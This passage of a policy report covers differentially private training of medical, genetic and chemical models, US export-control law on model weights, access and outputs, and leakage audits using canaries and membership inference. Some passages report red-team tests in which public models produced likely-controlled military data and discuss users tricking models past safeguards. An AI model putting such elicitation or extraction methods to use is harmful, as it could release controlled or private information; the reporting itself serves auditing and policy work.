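Differentially private training made VaultGemma much less accurate. It answered 51.8% of questions correctly on a test of school science, compared with 71.3% for Gemma 3, a non-private model of similar size. On a test of general knowledge, it scored 11.2%, compared with 39.8% for Gemma 3. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, scored 51.1% and 6.0% on the same two tests. Google concluded that private training produced models about as useful as non-private ones from roughly five years earlier.

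More computing power does not solve this by itself. McKenna and colleagues trained language models with 4.5 million to 778 million weights at many noise levels, then estimated how best to use a given amount of data, computation and privacy. The best private model was usually at least ten times smaller than the best non-private one. Beyond a certain point, extra computation barely helped unless developers also added data or accepted a larger ε.

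By one estimate, training a good model with a billion weights at ε ≈ 10 could take data from a billion people. No genetic study is close to that size, and even All of Us has only about 535,000 genomes. The estimate assumes each person contributes one short passage of text, so it may not apply to DNA. It also covers only training from scratch, while most laboratories with controlled data would fine-tune an existing model.

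### Accuracy in medicine, genetics and chemistry

Ziller and colleagues trained medical imaging models from scratch on three datasets. RadImageNet contains more than 1.3 million scans, which the models sorted into 165 categories. HAM10000 contains about 10,000 skin photographs, and the task was to identify those showing a condition that needed immediate treatment. The third dataset has only 131 CT scans, on which the models outlined the liver and any tumours. In the table, 100 is a perfect score. Zero means no better than guessing on the first two tasks, and no overlap with the correct outline for the liver and tumours.

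| ε | RadImageNet | Skin photographs | Liver outline | Tumour outline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0 | 15.6 | 42.8 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 37.5 | 74.7 | 3.0 |
| 20 (32 for RadImageNet) | 70.0 | 42.8 | 79.1 | 5.6 |
| 1 billion (1 trillion for RadImageNet) | 70.8 | 52.0 | 91.2 | 29.7 |
| No privacy | 71.8 | 51.7 | 91.6 | 28.4 |

At ε = 1, the RadImageNet model kept about 90% of its non-private score, while the skin model did little better than guessing. Much of this gap seems to be due to dataset size. Small datasets need more noise at the same ε, partly because each record tends to appear in a larger share of the batches and developers often make more passes over the data.

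In *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026) reviewed 74 studies and found that models often remained accurate enough for clinical use at ε ≈ 10, especially in imaging, but many lost a lot of accuracy at ε ≈ 1. The losses varied widely. In one study of brain scans, accuracy fell from 90.1% without differential privacy to 90% at ε = 10 and 81.6% at ε = 1. In a study of skin photographs, it fell from 69% to 61% at ε = 10 and about 43% at ε = 3.

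There are fewer results for genetics. One study in the review reported that the accuracy of a DNA sequence model fell from 96% to about 87% at ε = 1. Belfiore and colleagues trained a small generator of human mutation profiles at ε = 1, and it reproduced the mix of mutation types better than their other models. They suggest that the noise prevented overfitting. But none of their models, private or not, matched the real distribution of mutations along the chromosome, so this is weak evidence that differential privacy reduces accuracy only slightly. Nobody appears to have published a test of a large DNA foundation model fine-tuned with differential privacy on human genomes.

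The main result for molecules is much worse. Pejo and colleagues trained a network on 295,750 compounds to predict their activity against 2,808 biological targets. At ε = 7.3, the noise made the model useless. A tenth as much noise slightly reduced overfitting but gave an ε of 184,365, which is no meaningful privacy guarantee. Networks of this kind can have 192 million weights in their first layer alone, and private training adds noise to each, which may explain part of the failure. A smaller network that predicted one property, or one pretrained on public molecules, might do better.

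GenoBank.io told NIH that this kind of noise is incompatible with patient care. That claim is too broad, because it fits the results for small datasets and for Pejo and colleagues' network but not those for RadImageNet.

### Why rare cases suffer most

An average score can hide the loss of accuracy that matters most to a scientist. On the CT scans at ε = 20, the private model still outlined the liver fairly well, with a score of 79.1, but it scored only 5.6 on tumours and would give a doctor almost no help in finding them.

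Differentially private training caps each record's influence at the same level and adds the same noise whatever the record contains. If 10,000 patients share a pattern, their combined effect can be 1,000 times that of ten patients with a rare disease, so noise that barely affects the common pattern can hide the pattern of the rare disease.

The definition itself also limits what a model can learn from a single case. Suppose only one patient in the training data has a certain disease, and that without this patient's record there is a 1% chance that training produces a model able to recognise the disease in someone else. At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, including the record can raise that chance to at most 2.7%, and a better training method cannot raise this limit. With five such patients the limit rises to about 99%, so the definition would allow the model to learn the disease, although the noise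 might still prevent it.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often facts had to appear before a private model learned them. The researchers trained GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes, varying how often each fact appeared. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, or 900 times in all. At ε = 13 or below, the model learned none of the facts, even at that frequency. The experiment used only five facts at each frequency, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

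Private models also generated more false claims instead of just omitting what they hadn't learned. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and had it write about AI products newer than its original training data. About 37.7% of its claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8. Without fine-tuning, the model scored 32.9%, so at ε = 8 it had apparently learned nothing useful about these products from the new articles.

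The researchers think this happens because noise flattens the model's predictions, moving probability from the right answer to wrong ones. Perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, did not reveal the problem, because on many science topics the private model had better perplexity but made more factual errors. A laboratory that checked only average prediction error could therefore approve a private model that gets specific facts wrong.

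VaultGemma had a similar weakness. When it wrote about science topics from Wikipedia articles created after 2020, 39.5% of its claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was released before those articles existed.

Mohammadi and colleagues list only five medical studies that report how differential privacy affects different groups of patients, and note that several studies found wider gaps between groups. Small groups may therefore lose the most accuracy, even though their members are often the most exposed to membership inference without differential privacy.

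### Whether a large epsilon is worth having

Ziller and colleagues' differentially private models for small datasets matched the non-private ones only when ε reached a billion. At that value the mathematical guarantee is meaningless, and an attacker could in theory recover every image.

Ziller and colleagues reply that the theory assumes an unrealistically powerful attacker, who may already have the image they are looking for. They therefore tested a more plausible attacker, a dishonest server that coordinates federated learning between hospitals and can redesign the model to reveal its inputs. The server recovered all the images when differential privacy was not used, but none when it was, even at an ε of a billion or more. The researchers conclude that it is negligent to train models on sensitive data without any differential privacy.

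A small amount of noise may work so well because recovering an image is much harder than inferring membership. An attacker inferring membership needs only a yes-or-no answer, but recovering a scan requires millions of bits of information, and slight noise can spoil the copy. At ε = 20 on the skin photographs, the theoretical limit on the chance of recovering an image was 22.3% for the most powerful attacker but only 0.78% for one who did not already have the image.

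The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a large ε is enough for a public release. The server recovered every image from the unprotected models partly because it could make the models train on one image at a time. With the normal batch size for RadImageNet, it would have recovered less than 5% of the images even without differential privacy. The server also attacked the updates exchanged during training, which an outside user of the finished model never sees. The experiment did not test membership inference.

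Ziller and colleagues warn against treating their findings as permission to use any value of ε, because future attacks might come closer to the theoretical limit. A laboratory that releases a model at ε = 1 billion is relying on the failure of known attacks, just as it would with a leakage test. It can't claim to have ruled out future attacks, which weakens the original case for a guarantee. The noise is still worth adding if it barely reduces accuracy.

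### Removing duplicates and other cheap measures

Removing duplicates makes a model less likely to memorise a record, without adding noise. Nemecek and colleagues cite research in which it cut the memorised text that language models produced by a factor of ten. It can also strengthen the protection that differential privacy gives, since a record that appears only once doesn't have to rely on the weaker guarantee for groups of records. But it doesn't protect unique records, which are often the most sensitive ones in medicine and chemistry.

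Nobody has tested deduplication on collections of DNA sequences, according to Nemecek and colleagues, and it may not suit human genomes. Deleting near-duplicates would discard most of the dataset, while deleting only exact copies would leave in the rare variants that relatives share.

Pejo and colleagues tried other simple measures on their drug discovery model. The most successful was discarding very small changes to the weights before the companies shared them, since a change that comes from a single molecule tends to be small. This reduced the accuracy of an attack on the shared changes from 82.4% to 50%, no better than guessing, and the accuracy of an attack on the shared part of the model from 62.0% to 54.0%. The model's own accuracy rose from 70.8% to 73.4%. For a company that can't accept the loss of accuracy from differential privacy, this is clearly better than doing nothing. However,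 the researchers tested it only against their own attacks, and it offers no guarantee against others.

### Public pretraining with private fine-tuning

A model that has already learned general patterns from public data has less to learn from the controlled records, so noise reduces its accuracy less. *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. The researchers fine-tuned the same kind of network from five starting points to detect five medical findings. The table gives the AUC as a percentage, averaged over the datasets, where 50 is the score from random guessing.

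| Starting point | ε ≤ 1 | ε ≤ 9 | No privacy in fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 52.1 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Everyday images with labels | 66.8 | 72.6 | 84.6 |
| Everyday images without labels | 73.2 | 75.4 | 85.7 |
| Chest X-rays, private pretraining | 77.2 | 77.9 | 84.4 |
| Chest X-rays, ordinary pretraining | 82.1 | 83.0 | 87.1 |

Without differential privacy, the four pretrained models were within three points of one another. At ε ≤ 1, they were up to 15 points apart. Ordinary pretraining on chest X-rays reduced the performance loss from privacy to about 5 points. This pretraining helped most on the smallest dataset (12,000 training images) and also gave the best results for the patient group on which the models did worst.

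However, the guarantee covers only the data used in fine-tuning. The chest X-rays used for pretraining also came from real patients, and ordinary pretraining does not protect them. Sinha and colleagues warn that calling such a model "private" can create a false sense of security. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues therefore also pretrained a model privately. This lowered performance by about another 5 points at ε ≤ 1, but the model still outperformed every starting point that used no patient data.

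Scientists in some fields can avoid this problem because they already have models pretrained on public data. A laboratory could start from Evo 2, for example, and fine-tune it with differential privacy on controlled-access human genomes. A drug company could do the same with a model pretrained on public molecules. The X-ray results suggest that this would work much better than private training from scratch. But Evo 2 learned from species across all domains of life, and it isn't clear how much that would help with the small genetic differences between people.

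Private fine-tuning might also damage what a model already knows. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant loss when they tested GPT-J on topics from its original training data. But *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that private fine-tuning reduced the accuracy of Google's Gemma by 70%, 10% and 30% on different benchmarks. A laboratory would need to retest the model's general abilities as well as its performance on the new task.

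### Synthetic data

A laboratory can train a generator on the controlled data and publish the artificial records it produces, instead of sharing a model of the data. If the laboratory trains the generator with differential privacy, the same guarantee covers the records and anything others build from them. Outside scientists could then train as many models as they liked on the records without adding to the total ε. Without differential privacy, synthetic records have no such guarantee, and Oprisanu and colleagues inferred membership in the training data from synthetic genomes alone.

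The synthetic records are less useful than real ones, and noise makes them worse. *Toward Sharing Brain Images* describes a private generator of brain scans with the blood vessels already marked. A second model, trained only on these synthetic scans, outlined the vessels in real ones. It scored 0.75 out of 1 when the generator had an ε of 7.4, compared with 0.84 without privacy. Below ε = 5, the scores fell under 0.61, which the researchers considered unusable. In a study of synthetic patient records that Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed, the AUC fell from 80% to 68% at ε = 10 and to 66% at ε = 1.

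Like any other private model, a private generator has difficulty with rare diseases. It may produce too few convincing cases or get their details wrong, and outside scientists who have never seen the real records could not easily notice. The data holder could help by running the scientists' finished analyses on the real data and returning the results, but each result would reveal a little more about the patients and would have to count towards the total ε.

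## When a model's answer counts as an export

Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about any one record, but export law restricts sharing certain technical information with foreigners regardless of which record it came from. A US laboratory that trains a model on restricted engineering data may therefore need a government licence before a foreign colleague can use it, even if that colleague works in the same laboratory.

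Three departments run separate systems for unclassified information, and classified information has its own, stricter rules. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military uses. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives advanced AI chips, specialised radios and fracking equipment as examples. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover weapons and other items on its Munitions List. The Department of Energy's Part 810 rules cover nuclear technology such as reactor designs and uranium enrichment.

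Most personal data falls outside all three. A model that revealed a patient's diagnosis would breach the patient's privacy, but a diagnosis isn't information for making or using a controlled product.

### Technology, technical data and release

The Commerce Department controls "technology", which is information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The State Department's equivalent is "technical data". The definition in the government's online regulations, eCFR's *Technical data*, includes information required to design, build, operate, repair or modify a military item. Blueprints, photographs and instructions can qualify, as can software directly related to such an item. The definition excludes general scientific and engineering principles that universities commonly teach.

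Sending controlled information out of the United States is an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* also counts "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, which is called a deemed export. The State Department has a matching rule for technical data in *22 C.F.R. § 120.50*. Bloomfield and colleagues explain that if an American shares controlled information with a Canadian in a Manhattan office, the law treats the conversation as an export to Canada.

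A release happens when a foreign person inspects an item that reveals controlled information, or receives the information in speech or writing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security explained in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that theoretical or potential access is not a release, and that someone who briefly sees a machine has not necessarily learned how to build it. The Department of State takes the same position on potential access in *International Traffic in Arms* (2016). This matters because a model may contain a controlled fact that no user has ever retrieved.

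### Whose nationality counts

None of the three departments treats US permanent residents or people granted asylum as foreign. For everyone else, the departments differ in how they determine nationality. Suppose an engineer was a citizen of both India and Canada and has formally renounced her Indian citizenship.

| | Commerce | State | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Technology for dual-use and some military items | Technical data for items on the Munitions List | Unclassified nuclear technology and assistance |
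| Nationality that counts | Most recent citizenship or permanent residency | Every citizenship ever held, and current permanent residency | Every current citizenship and permanent residency |
| The engineer's nationality | Canadian, if that is her most recent | Canadian and Indian | Usually Canadian only |

The Energy column follows the Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions*, which discusses an almost identical case. The engineer might be allowed to see a laboratory's reactor data but need a separate authorisation for its missile data. If the laboratory trained one model on both, it would have to check her against both sets of rules before sharing anything the model had retained.

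A deemed export doesn't always require an individual licence. Bloomfield and colleagues note that the Commerce Department lets companies share certain biological technology with nationals of Australia Group members without a licence. The group's 43 members cooperate against chemical and biological weapons. The Energy Department gives general permission for many transfers to listed countries such as France and Japan, but not for enrichment or reprocessing technology. The State Department requires authorisation for nearly every export of technical data.

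### Published information and fundamental research

All three departments exclude information that is already public, but their tests differ. Commerce counts information as published once anyone can obtain it without restrictions on passing it on, so posting it on a public website is enough. When the bureau proposed its current definition in 2015, a commenter objected that this was a loophole because the website might be obscure, but the bureau kept the rule. State's "public domain" exclusion depends on particular channels, such as bookshops and public libraries, so information that meets Commerce's test may still fail State's.

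Commerce also excludes the results of fundamental research. Fundamental research is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results scientists ordinarily publish, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The exclusion doesn't cover controlled information that researchers receive to do the work.

For example, an aerospace company might give a university export-controlled data from engine tests to train a model, and the data would stay controlled. The university could argue that the model is a research result, provided the university is free to publish it, but would lose this argument if it chose to keep the model private. The argument would also be weak for any test data the model could reproduce, since that data existed before the research began.

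The company can check the work before publication without ending the exclusion, as long as it checks only for accidental disclosure of its own proprietary information. A leakage test by the company seems to qualify, although the regulations don't mention models in this context.

### Giving a foreign colleague the weights

If a file contains controlled technology, sending it abroad is an export, whatever its format. It is disputed whether a model's weights contain the controlled data used to train it.

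NIH settled the equivalent question for genomes by declaring that generative models trained on controlled data are derivatives of it. Neither Commerce nor State appears to have published a similar declaration. In *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies*, the US law firm Friling Law takes the view that weights may be technical data if they reflect the characteristics or capabilities of a controlled system. It says the same of training datasets, including the output of simulations based on controlled missions. SIPRI's *Regulating transfers of AI algorithms, training data and models* also says export controls may apply to models and their training data.

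However, both departments define controlled information by its content and use, not its history. If nobody can get a controlled fact out of a model, it's hard to say what controlled information a foreign colleague has received with the weights. On this reading, training on controlled data is a reason to check the model but doesn't by itself make the model controlled.

Evidence about leakage would then affect the legal answer. If users can extract a controlled drawing from a model, its weights are in effect a copy of the drawing. Inferring only that a certain report was in the training data would probably not help them build anything. But a model that has combined 400 tests into an accurate estimate of a secret constant might be controlled even if nobody could recover any of the tests from it.

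Commerce's rule for mixtures might offer a partial answer. When a foreign company combines its own technology with controlled US technology, the result usually falls outside Commerce's rules if the US part makes up no more than 25% of its value, or 10% for the most restricted destinations. For some jet engine technology, any US share keeps the result under the rules. A German laboratory that trained a model partly on US data could try to use this rule, but it's unclear how to work out what share of the model's value came from that data.

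Commerce came closest to a general rule on weights with the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule controlled the unpublished weights of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, regardless of their training data. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing it. In April 2026 the regulations still contained a provision on weights produced abroad, under which fine-tuning does not free such weights from control. The provision did not address whether fine-tuning an ordinary model on controlled data brings that model under control.

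Giving a foreign person a model's weights inside the United States may also count as an export, even if that person never extracts any controlled technology from them. Handing over the weights is not in itself a release, because no one can learn an engine design by looking at billions of numbers, and potential access is not enough. But the deemed-export rule also covers "otherwise transferring" technology, which may include handing over a file before anyone has read it. Commerce's encryption exemption supports this broader reading. It covers encrypted technology sent abroad only if the encryption meets set conditions, and it would hardly be necessary if sending an unreadable file were never an export.

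Under Commerce's rules, a laboratory might need a licence to send weights to one colleague in China but not to post them on a public website, because they would then count as published and fall outside the rules. But Friling Law warns that the public-domain exception in State's rules is narrow and that an improper disclosure may itself be a violation. Contracts and secrecy laws may also forbid publication. Developers of an open model such as Genesis-Science-1 therefore still have to keep controlled military and nuclear data out of the training set.

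### Giving access to the model

A laboratory can keep the weights on its own server and let foreign colleagues send questions to the model. For years, Commerce's position suggested that this alone was not an export. Mayer Brown cites advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau said that letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Companies relied heavily on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June 2026.

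Under this approach, a colleague with an account on the server receives controlled information only if the model reveals it, and that answer may be a release. However, the advisory opinions concerned ordinary cloud software, and a program that performs a calculation is less likely than a language model to describe to its user how to build something.

State also says that potential access is not a release, but that if a foreign person obtains technical data, whoever provided the access is an exporter. Its newer definition of a release, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Release*, includes using a password or similar information to "cause or enable" a foreign person to access unencrypted technical data. The National Law Review warns companies not to rely too heavily on State's earlier reassurance, because someone might now commit a violation by mistakenly giving a foreign colleague access to a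 drive, even if the colleague never opens it.

The Department of Energy's guidance could be stricter still. It says Part 810 applies if an employer gives a foreign national physical or electronic access to reactor design or operating information as part of their job. It doesn't say whether giving them access to a model trained on that information counts.

### The letters to Anthropic

Commerce departed from its earlier position on remote access on 12 June 2026, when it told the AI company Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. The order applied worldwide and included Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it shut both models down for everyone.

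Commerce relaxed the order in stages. On 26 June it lifted the requirement for Mythos 5 for selected "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had eased the controls further, and the company restored worldwide access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). S&P Global (2026) described the reversal as partial.

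The order arose from officials' fear that users could bypass the models' safeguards and get help with cyberattacks, including finding unknown software flaws and writing code to exploit them. It had nothing to do with leaked training data, so it is no evidence that either model had memorised controlled information. It matters here because Commerce treated access to a model as something it could license, even before the model gave a particular answer.

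The letter relied on two legal powers. One lets Commerce place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave some factual basis for claiming such a risk, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person in every country. The letter didn't identify any controlled product that the models were needed to develop, produce or use, so it is unclear how the models met the definition of "technology".

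Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* describes the same difficulty with access. Congress and the agencies designed export controls for transfers of an identifiable item from one party to another, but anyone can query an online model at any time.

By 30 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, had sued to overturn the order. It argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its legal authority. A bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give Commerce explicit power to regulate remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that Commerce lacked this power, which is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a law to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

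Officials have kept the option of using such letters again. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew it had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models. He was referring to companies that did not follow the president's June executive order, under which developers can voluntarily show the government new models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks because the arrangement is backed by the threat of export controls. Kessler also said that other departments don't have to review Commerce's letters, as they do licence applications.

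If Commerce extended this reasoning to scientific models, a laboratory might need a licence for foreign users even if its model had never leaked anything. Mayer Brown also suggests a narrower reading, that the government was responding to the cyber abilities of two unusually powerful models and made no claim over models in general. On that reading, the old advisory opinions would still protect most remote access.

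### When the model produces controlled information

A model can produce controlled information even if it learned only from public sources. The Law Reform Institute, a US legal policy group, argues in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that existing law already covers such output. The definitions of technology and technical data depend on what the information can be used for. A missile guidance design would be equally dangerous and equally controlled whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

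The Institute tested publicly available models from four leading US developers. It worked with a specialist who had helped State decide which items its rules cover, and asked the models about several categories of military items. Every model produced information that would probably count as technical data in at least one category. The testers asked straightforward questions and did not try to get around the models' safeguards. The Institute did not disclose the categories, to avoid helping anyone evade the rules.

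The test was a proof of concept and did not measure how often models produce such information. Its items were not designed to check whether answers were correct, so a model that confidently gave the wrong dimensions for a part might have looked more dangerous than it was. The conclusion also rests on an expert's judgement that the information would "likely" be controlled.

The test also did not show that any model had leaked controlled training data. The models may have combined public facts or worked out an answer from general engineering knowledge. To show leakage, the testers would have needed to trace an answer to controlled training data. The Institute was not testing for leakage, and whether an answer was leaked may not matter for export law, since a foreign user who receives a controlled design can do the same things with it wherever it came from.

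The Institute gives three reasons why an answer based on public information is often not itself public. A model may combine scattered facts into something that no source contains. Some of its sources may not meet the legal tests for publication, especially the State Department's. And an answer sent to one user is not available to the public just because anyone could have asked the question.

The Department of Energy's guidance supports the first reason, since it says that an analysis of public information may be subject to Part 810 if the analysis itself isn't public. But a public fact does not become secret when a model repeats it. The difficult cases are in between, where a model arranges published facts into instructions that nobody had written down. An expert may need hours to classify one such answer, and must know the user's nationality and location to decide whether it needs a licence.

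### Who is the exporter

Commerce defines the exporter as the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control" the sending of an item abroad. The Law Reform Institute argues that when a foreign user obtains controlled information from a model, the company that deployed it fits this description best. The user is the recipient, and the company decides who gets an account, what safeguards the model has and whether to offer it. The company therefore controls the export, even if it can't predict each answer.

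The Institute limits this argument to models whose weights stay private and whose developer also runs the service. A laboratory that fine-tunes a model on controlled data and hosts it on its own server would be in much the same position. Responsibility is less clear if one company supplies the original model, a laboratory fine-tunes it and a third organisation runs it for users. Bloomfield and colleagues, two of whom work at the Institute, say only that the "developer or deployer" could be responsible.

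State's 2016 explanation supports the Institute because it treats whoever provides access as the exporter once a foreign person obtains the data. Commerce's explanation from the same year is less helpful to the Institute. Commerce said that someone who uses a password or hacks into a database to take controlled technology causes the release, even when the release is to themselves, and that the database's unwitting owner does not. The owner would be liable if it had conspired with the thief or had known what the thief would do.

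The Institute rejects the argument that a user who tricks a company's model into revealing a controlled drawing is like someone who hacks a database, saying that a trick would not automatically excuse the company. The comparison is strongest when a user deliberately defeats a safeguard that normally works. It is much weaker when the model gives a controlled answer to an ordinary question, as the models in the Institute's test did, because the company invited users' questions and its own system wrote the reply.

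The Institute wrote in 2025 that neither Commerce nor State had issued authoritative guidance on model outputs. The letters to Anthropic did not settle who exports a particular answer, because they required a licence before anyone had access.

### Technology control plans

Organisations that handle controlled information, such as universities, national laboratories and defence companies, often write a technology control plan, which sets out who may use the information and how to keep it from everyone else. The Law Reform Institute recommends these plans for AI companies whose foreign employees use unreleased models, which may have fewer safeguards than the public versions. The measures it lists are staff screening, logs of what staff ask the model, computer and building security, training, and regular audits.

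Commerce's regulations describe similar measures for some foreign organisations that want to share controlled technology with employees from other countries. Under one option, the organisation must have employees sign non-disclosure agreements, screen them for substantive contacts with certain restricted countries, and maintain a technology security plan. It must keep the screening records for five years or for as long as the person works there, whichever is longer, and show them to Commerce on request.

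A laboratory with a model trained on restricted engine tests could adapt such a plan. It would record which controlled datasets the model was trained on and which department's rules covered each. It would then check every user's nationality under those rules, obtain any licences required, and give accounts only to approved people. It could also search the logs for answers that contained controlled details and suspend access if it found any. This is easier for a laboratory with 50 known users than for a company with millions of anonymous users, who can lie about where they are.

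A plan limits who can query the model, but it doesn't change what the model has retained. It also stops working if an approved user shares the weights. It doesn't replace a licence either, so a foreign colleague may still need authorisation even if the laboratory keeps careful logs.

The plan also has to cover the people who test the model. If a British specialist working in California gets the model to reproduce a controlled drawing, that could be an export to Britain. Bloomfield and colleagues describe this problem in tests for biological weapons risks, where sharing prompts, answers or reports with foreign experts may need permission. A first authorisation can take a month or more, while companies often want to finish testing within weeks. Companies can instead use only American testers, but they may lose people with the right expertise. OpenAI asked the White House in October 2025 for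 general permission to carry out such tests.

### Strict liability for a leak that is only probable

According to the Law Reform Institute, civil liability for export violations is strict, so a company can be liable for an unauthorised export it did not intend. A leakage test may suggest that a model is unlikely to reveal controlled information, but if the model does reveal it to a foreign user, the company can still be liable for the export.

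Suppose each question from a user who needs a licence has a chance q of producing controlled information, and such users ask n questions. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one unauthorised release is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

With q at one in a million, 50 foreign users who each ask 200 questions a year would create a risk of about 1% a year. At the same leak rate, a public service that received 3 million such questions would face a risk of about 95%. The real risk could be much higher if some users deliberately searched for controlled information, since their questions would be more likely than average to elicit it.

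The Institute concludes that developers of public models have no good option. They can't reliably classify every answer as the model produces it, and blocking every technical subject affected by export law would make the models far less useful. If they do neither, they risk violations. The Institute therefore wants the government to set stricter expectations for the most sensitive technologies and more flexible ones for the rest, and to consider whether foreign models already provide the same information.

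Penalties can still vary under strict liability. State said in 2016 that it would consider all the circumstances of an unauthorised release and the "relative culpability" of everyone involved. A laboratory that had tested its model, screened its users and stopped a leak quickly would have a better case than one that had done nothing. But it would be relying on the department's judgement after the event, because neither department appears to have specified a leakage rate below which an owner would be protected.

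Downloaded weights make the problem harder, because the owner can no longer count or limit the questions people ask the model. A foreign colleague might receive a model that passes every test in 2026, and someone might extract a controlled drawing from it in 2031. If the original transfer was not an export, it is unclear whether the laboratory would become responsible for one five years later. Commerce's reasoning about databases suggests that the person who extracted the drawing would be responsible, while State's suggests that whoever provided the access would be. A laboratory with military data therefore has more reason to keep the weights on its own server.

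Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that he expected the government to write more rules on the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Those rules might barely address a small scientific model with ordinary abilities that was trained on controlled data.

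## What an audit can and cannot show about leakage

A leakage audit is a test or proof meant to show how much a model reveals about its training data. Published audits take four main forms. An auditor can try known attacks on a finished model, measure how well it memorised planted canaries, estimate a lower bound on epsilon, or check a proof that training followed a stated private procedure.

| Audit | What the auditor needs | What a pass means |
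|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | The finished model, and training records to check the results against | The attacks tried rarely or never worked |
| Planted canaries | Control over a small part of the training data, then access to the finished model | The model retained little of the canaries |
| Lower bound on epsilon | Records that someone included or left out at random, and the model's scores for them | The attack gave no evidence that epsilon is higher than claimed |
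| Proof of private training | A cryptographic proof from the developer, but not the data or the model | Training followed the stated steps, so the stated epsilon holds |

Only a proof of private training puts an upper limit on what any attacker could learn. The other audits can show that a model leaks at least a certain amount, but they cannot rule out that it leaks more.

### What a clean result from known attacks means

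Trying known attacks takes the least preparation, because the auditor can start after training has finished. The University of Dundee's Health Informatics Centre runs such attacks before it releases a model. But even if every attack fails, the model may still leak training data.

Suppose testers run 10,000 independent trials and find no leaks. If each trial had a chance p of producing a leak, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − p)^10,000. The highest leak rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

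(1 − p)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ 10,000 = 0.03%

At that rate, a million similar queries would produce about 300 leaks. If each trial had tested a different person's record, a rate of 0.03% would correspond to about 160 of the 535,000 people in the All of Us genome collection. To bring the limit down to one in a million, the testers would need about 3 million trials without a leak.

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. Ten thousand trials using slight variations on ten prompts provide much less evidence than ten thousand unrelated trials. The limit also applies only to queries like those the testers sent, while an attacker would look for the queries most likely to work.

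A clean result from one attack also doesn't show that other attacks would fail. Mao and colleagues found no long matches to the training data among the most probable continuations from 27 runs of Evo 2, although other outputs from the same runs did match. Even if the runs were independent, 27 clean results would rule out only leak rates above about 10%, and a larger test of the most probable continuations might still have missed the leak.

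### How the choice of canary changes the result

An auditor who uses canaries knows exactly what to look for. If the auditor plants half of them in the training data and holds out the rest, the held-out half shows how often the model would produce a match by chance. But some canaries are much easier to memorise than others, so a badly chosen set can make a leaky model look safe.

Developers of commercial language models who planted random strings in the training data reported that their models memorised little, while outside researchers extracted plenty of training text from similar models. Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, think the findings differ because the developers measured strings that were not especially memorable and the researchers searched for whatever was easiest to extract.

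Panda and colleagues designed canaries that end in a token that is rare in the training data, and they needed only 1,000 of them in a fine-tuning dataset of 36 million tokens. On Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, a simple membership test detected 49.6% of these canaries at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 4.2% of the older kind.

A year later, Google researchers found that newer canaries could still miss leakage. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model Gemma 3 on emails from the energy company Enron that had become public during a federal investigation. They had Gemma write 6,000 artificial emails, using more random word choices than usual, and planted half of them in the fine-tuning data. These canaries gave stronger results than random tokens, real emails, templates filled with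 invented personal details, and one of Panda and colleagues' designs.

Completely random text was often a poor canary. Mitchell and colleagues mostly used LoRA, which trains few weights, and these seem to have been too few to memorise such text. With more trainable weights, the model memorised more random canaries. The best canary also depended on the attack, because membership inference worked best on very random emails and reconstruction on more natural ones.

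In one experiment, whether the model passed the audit depended on the choice of canary. The team trained a 1-billion-weight version of Gemma with so little differential privacy noise that it gave no meaningful guarantee. Only the artificial email canaries revealed leakage above the level the team considered worrying, a true-positive rate of 75% at a false-positive rate of 25%.

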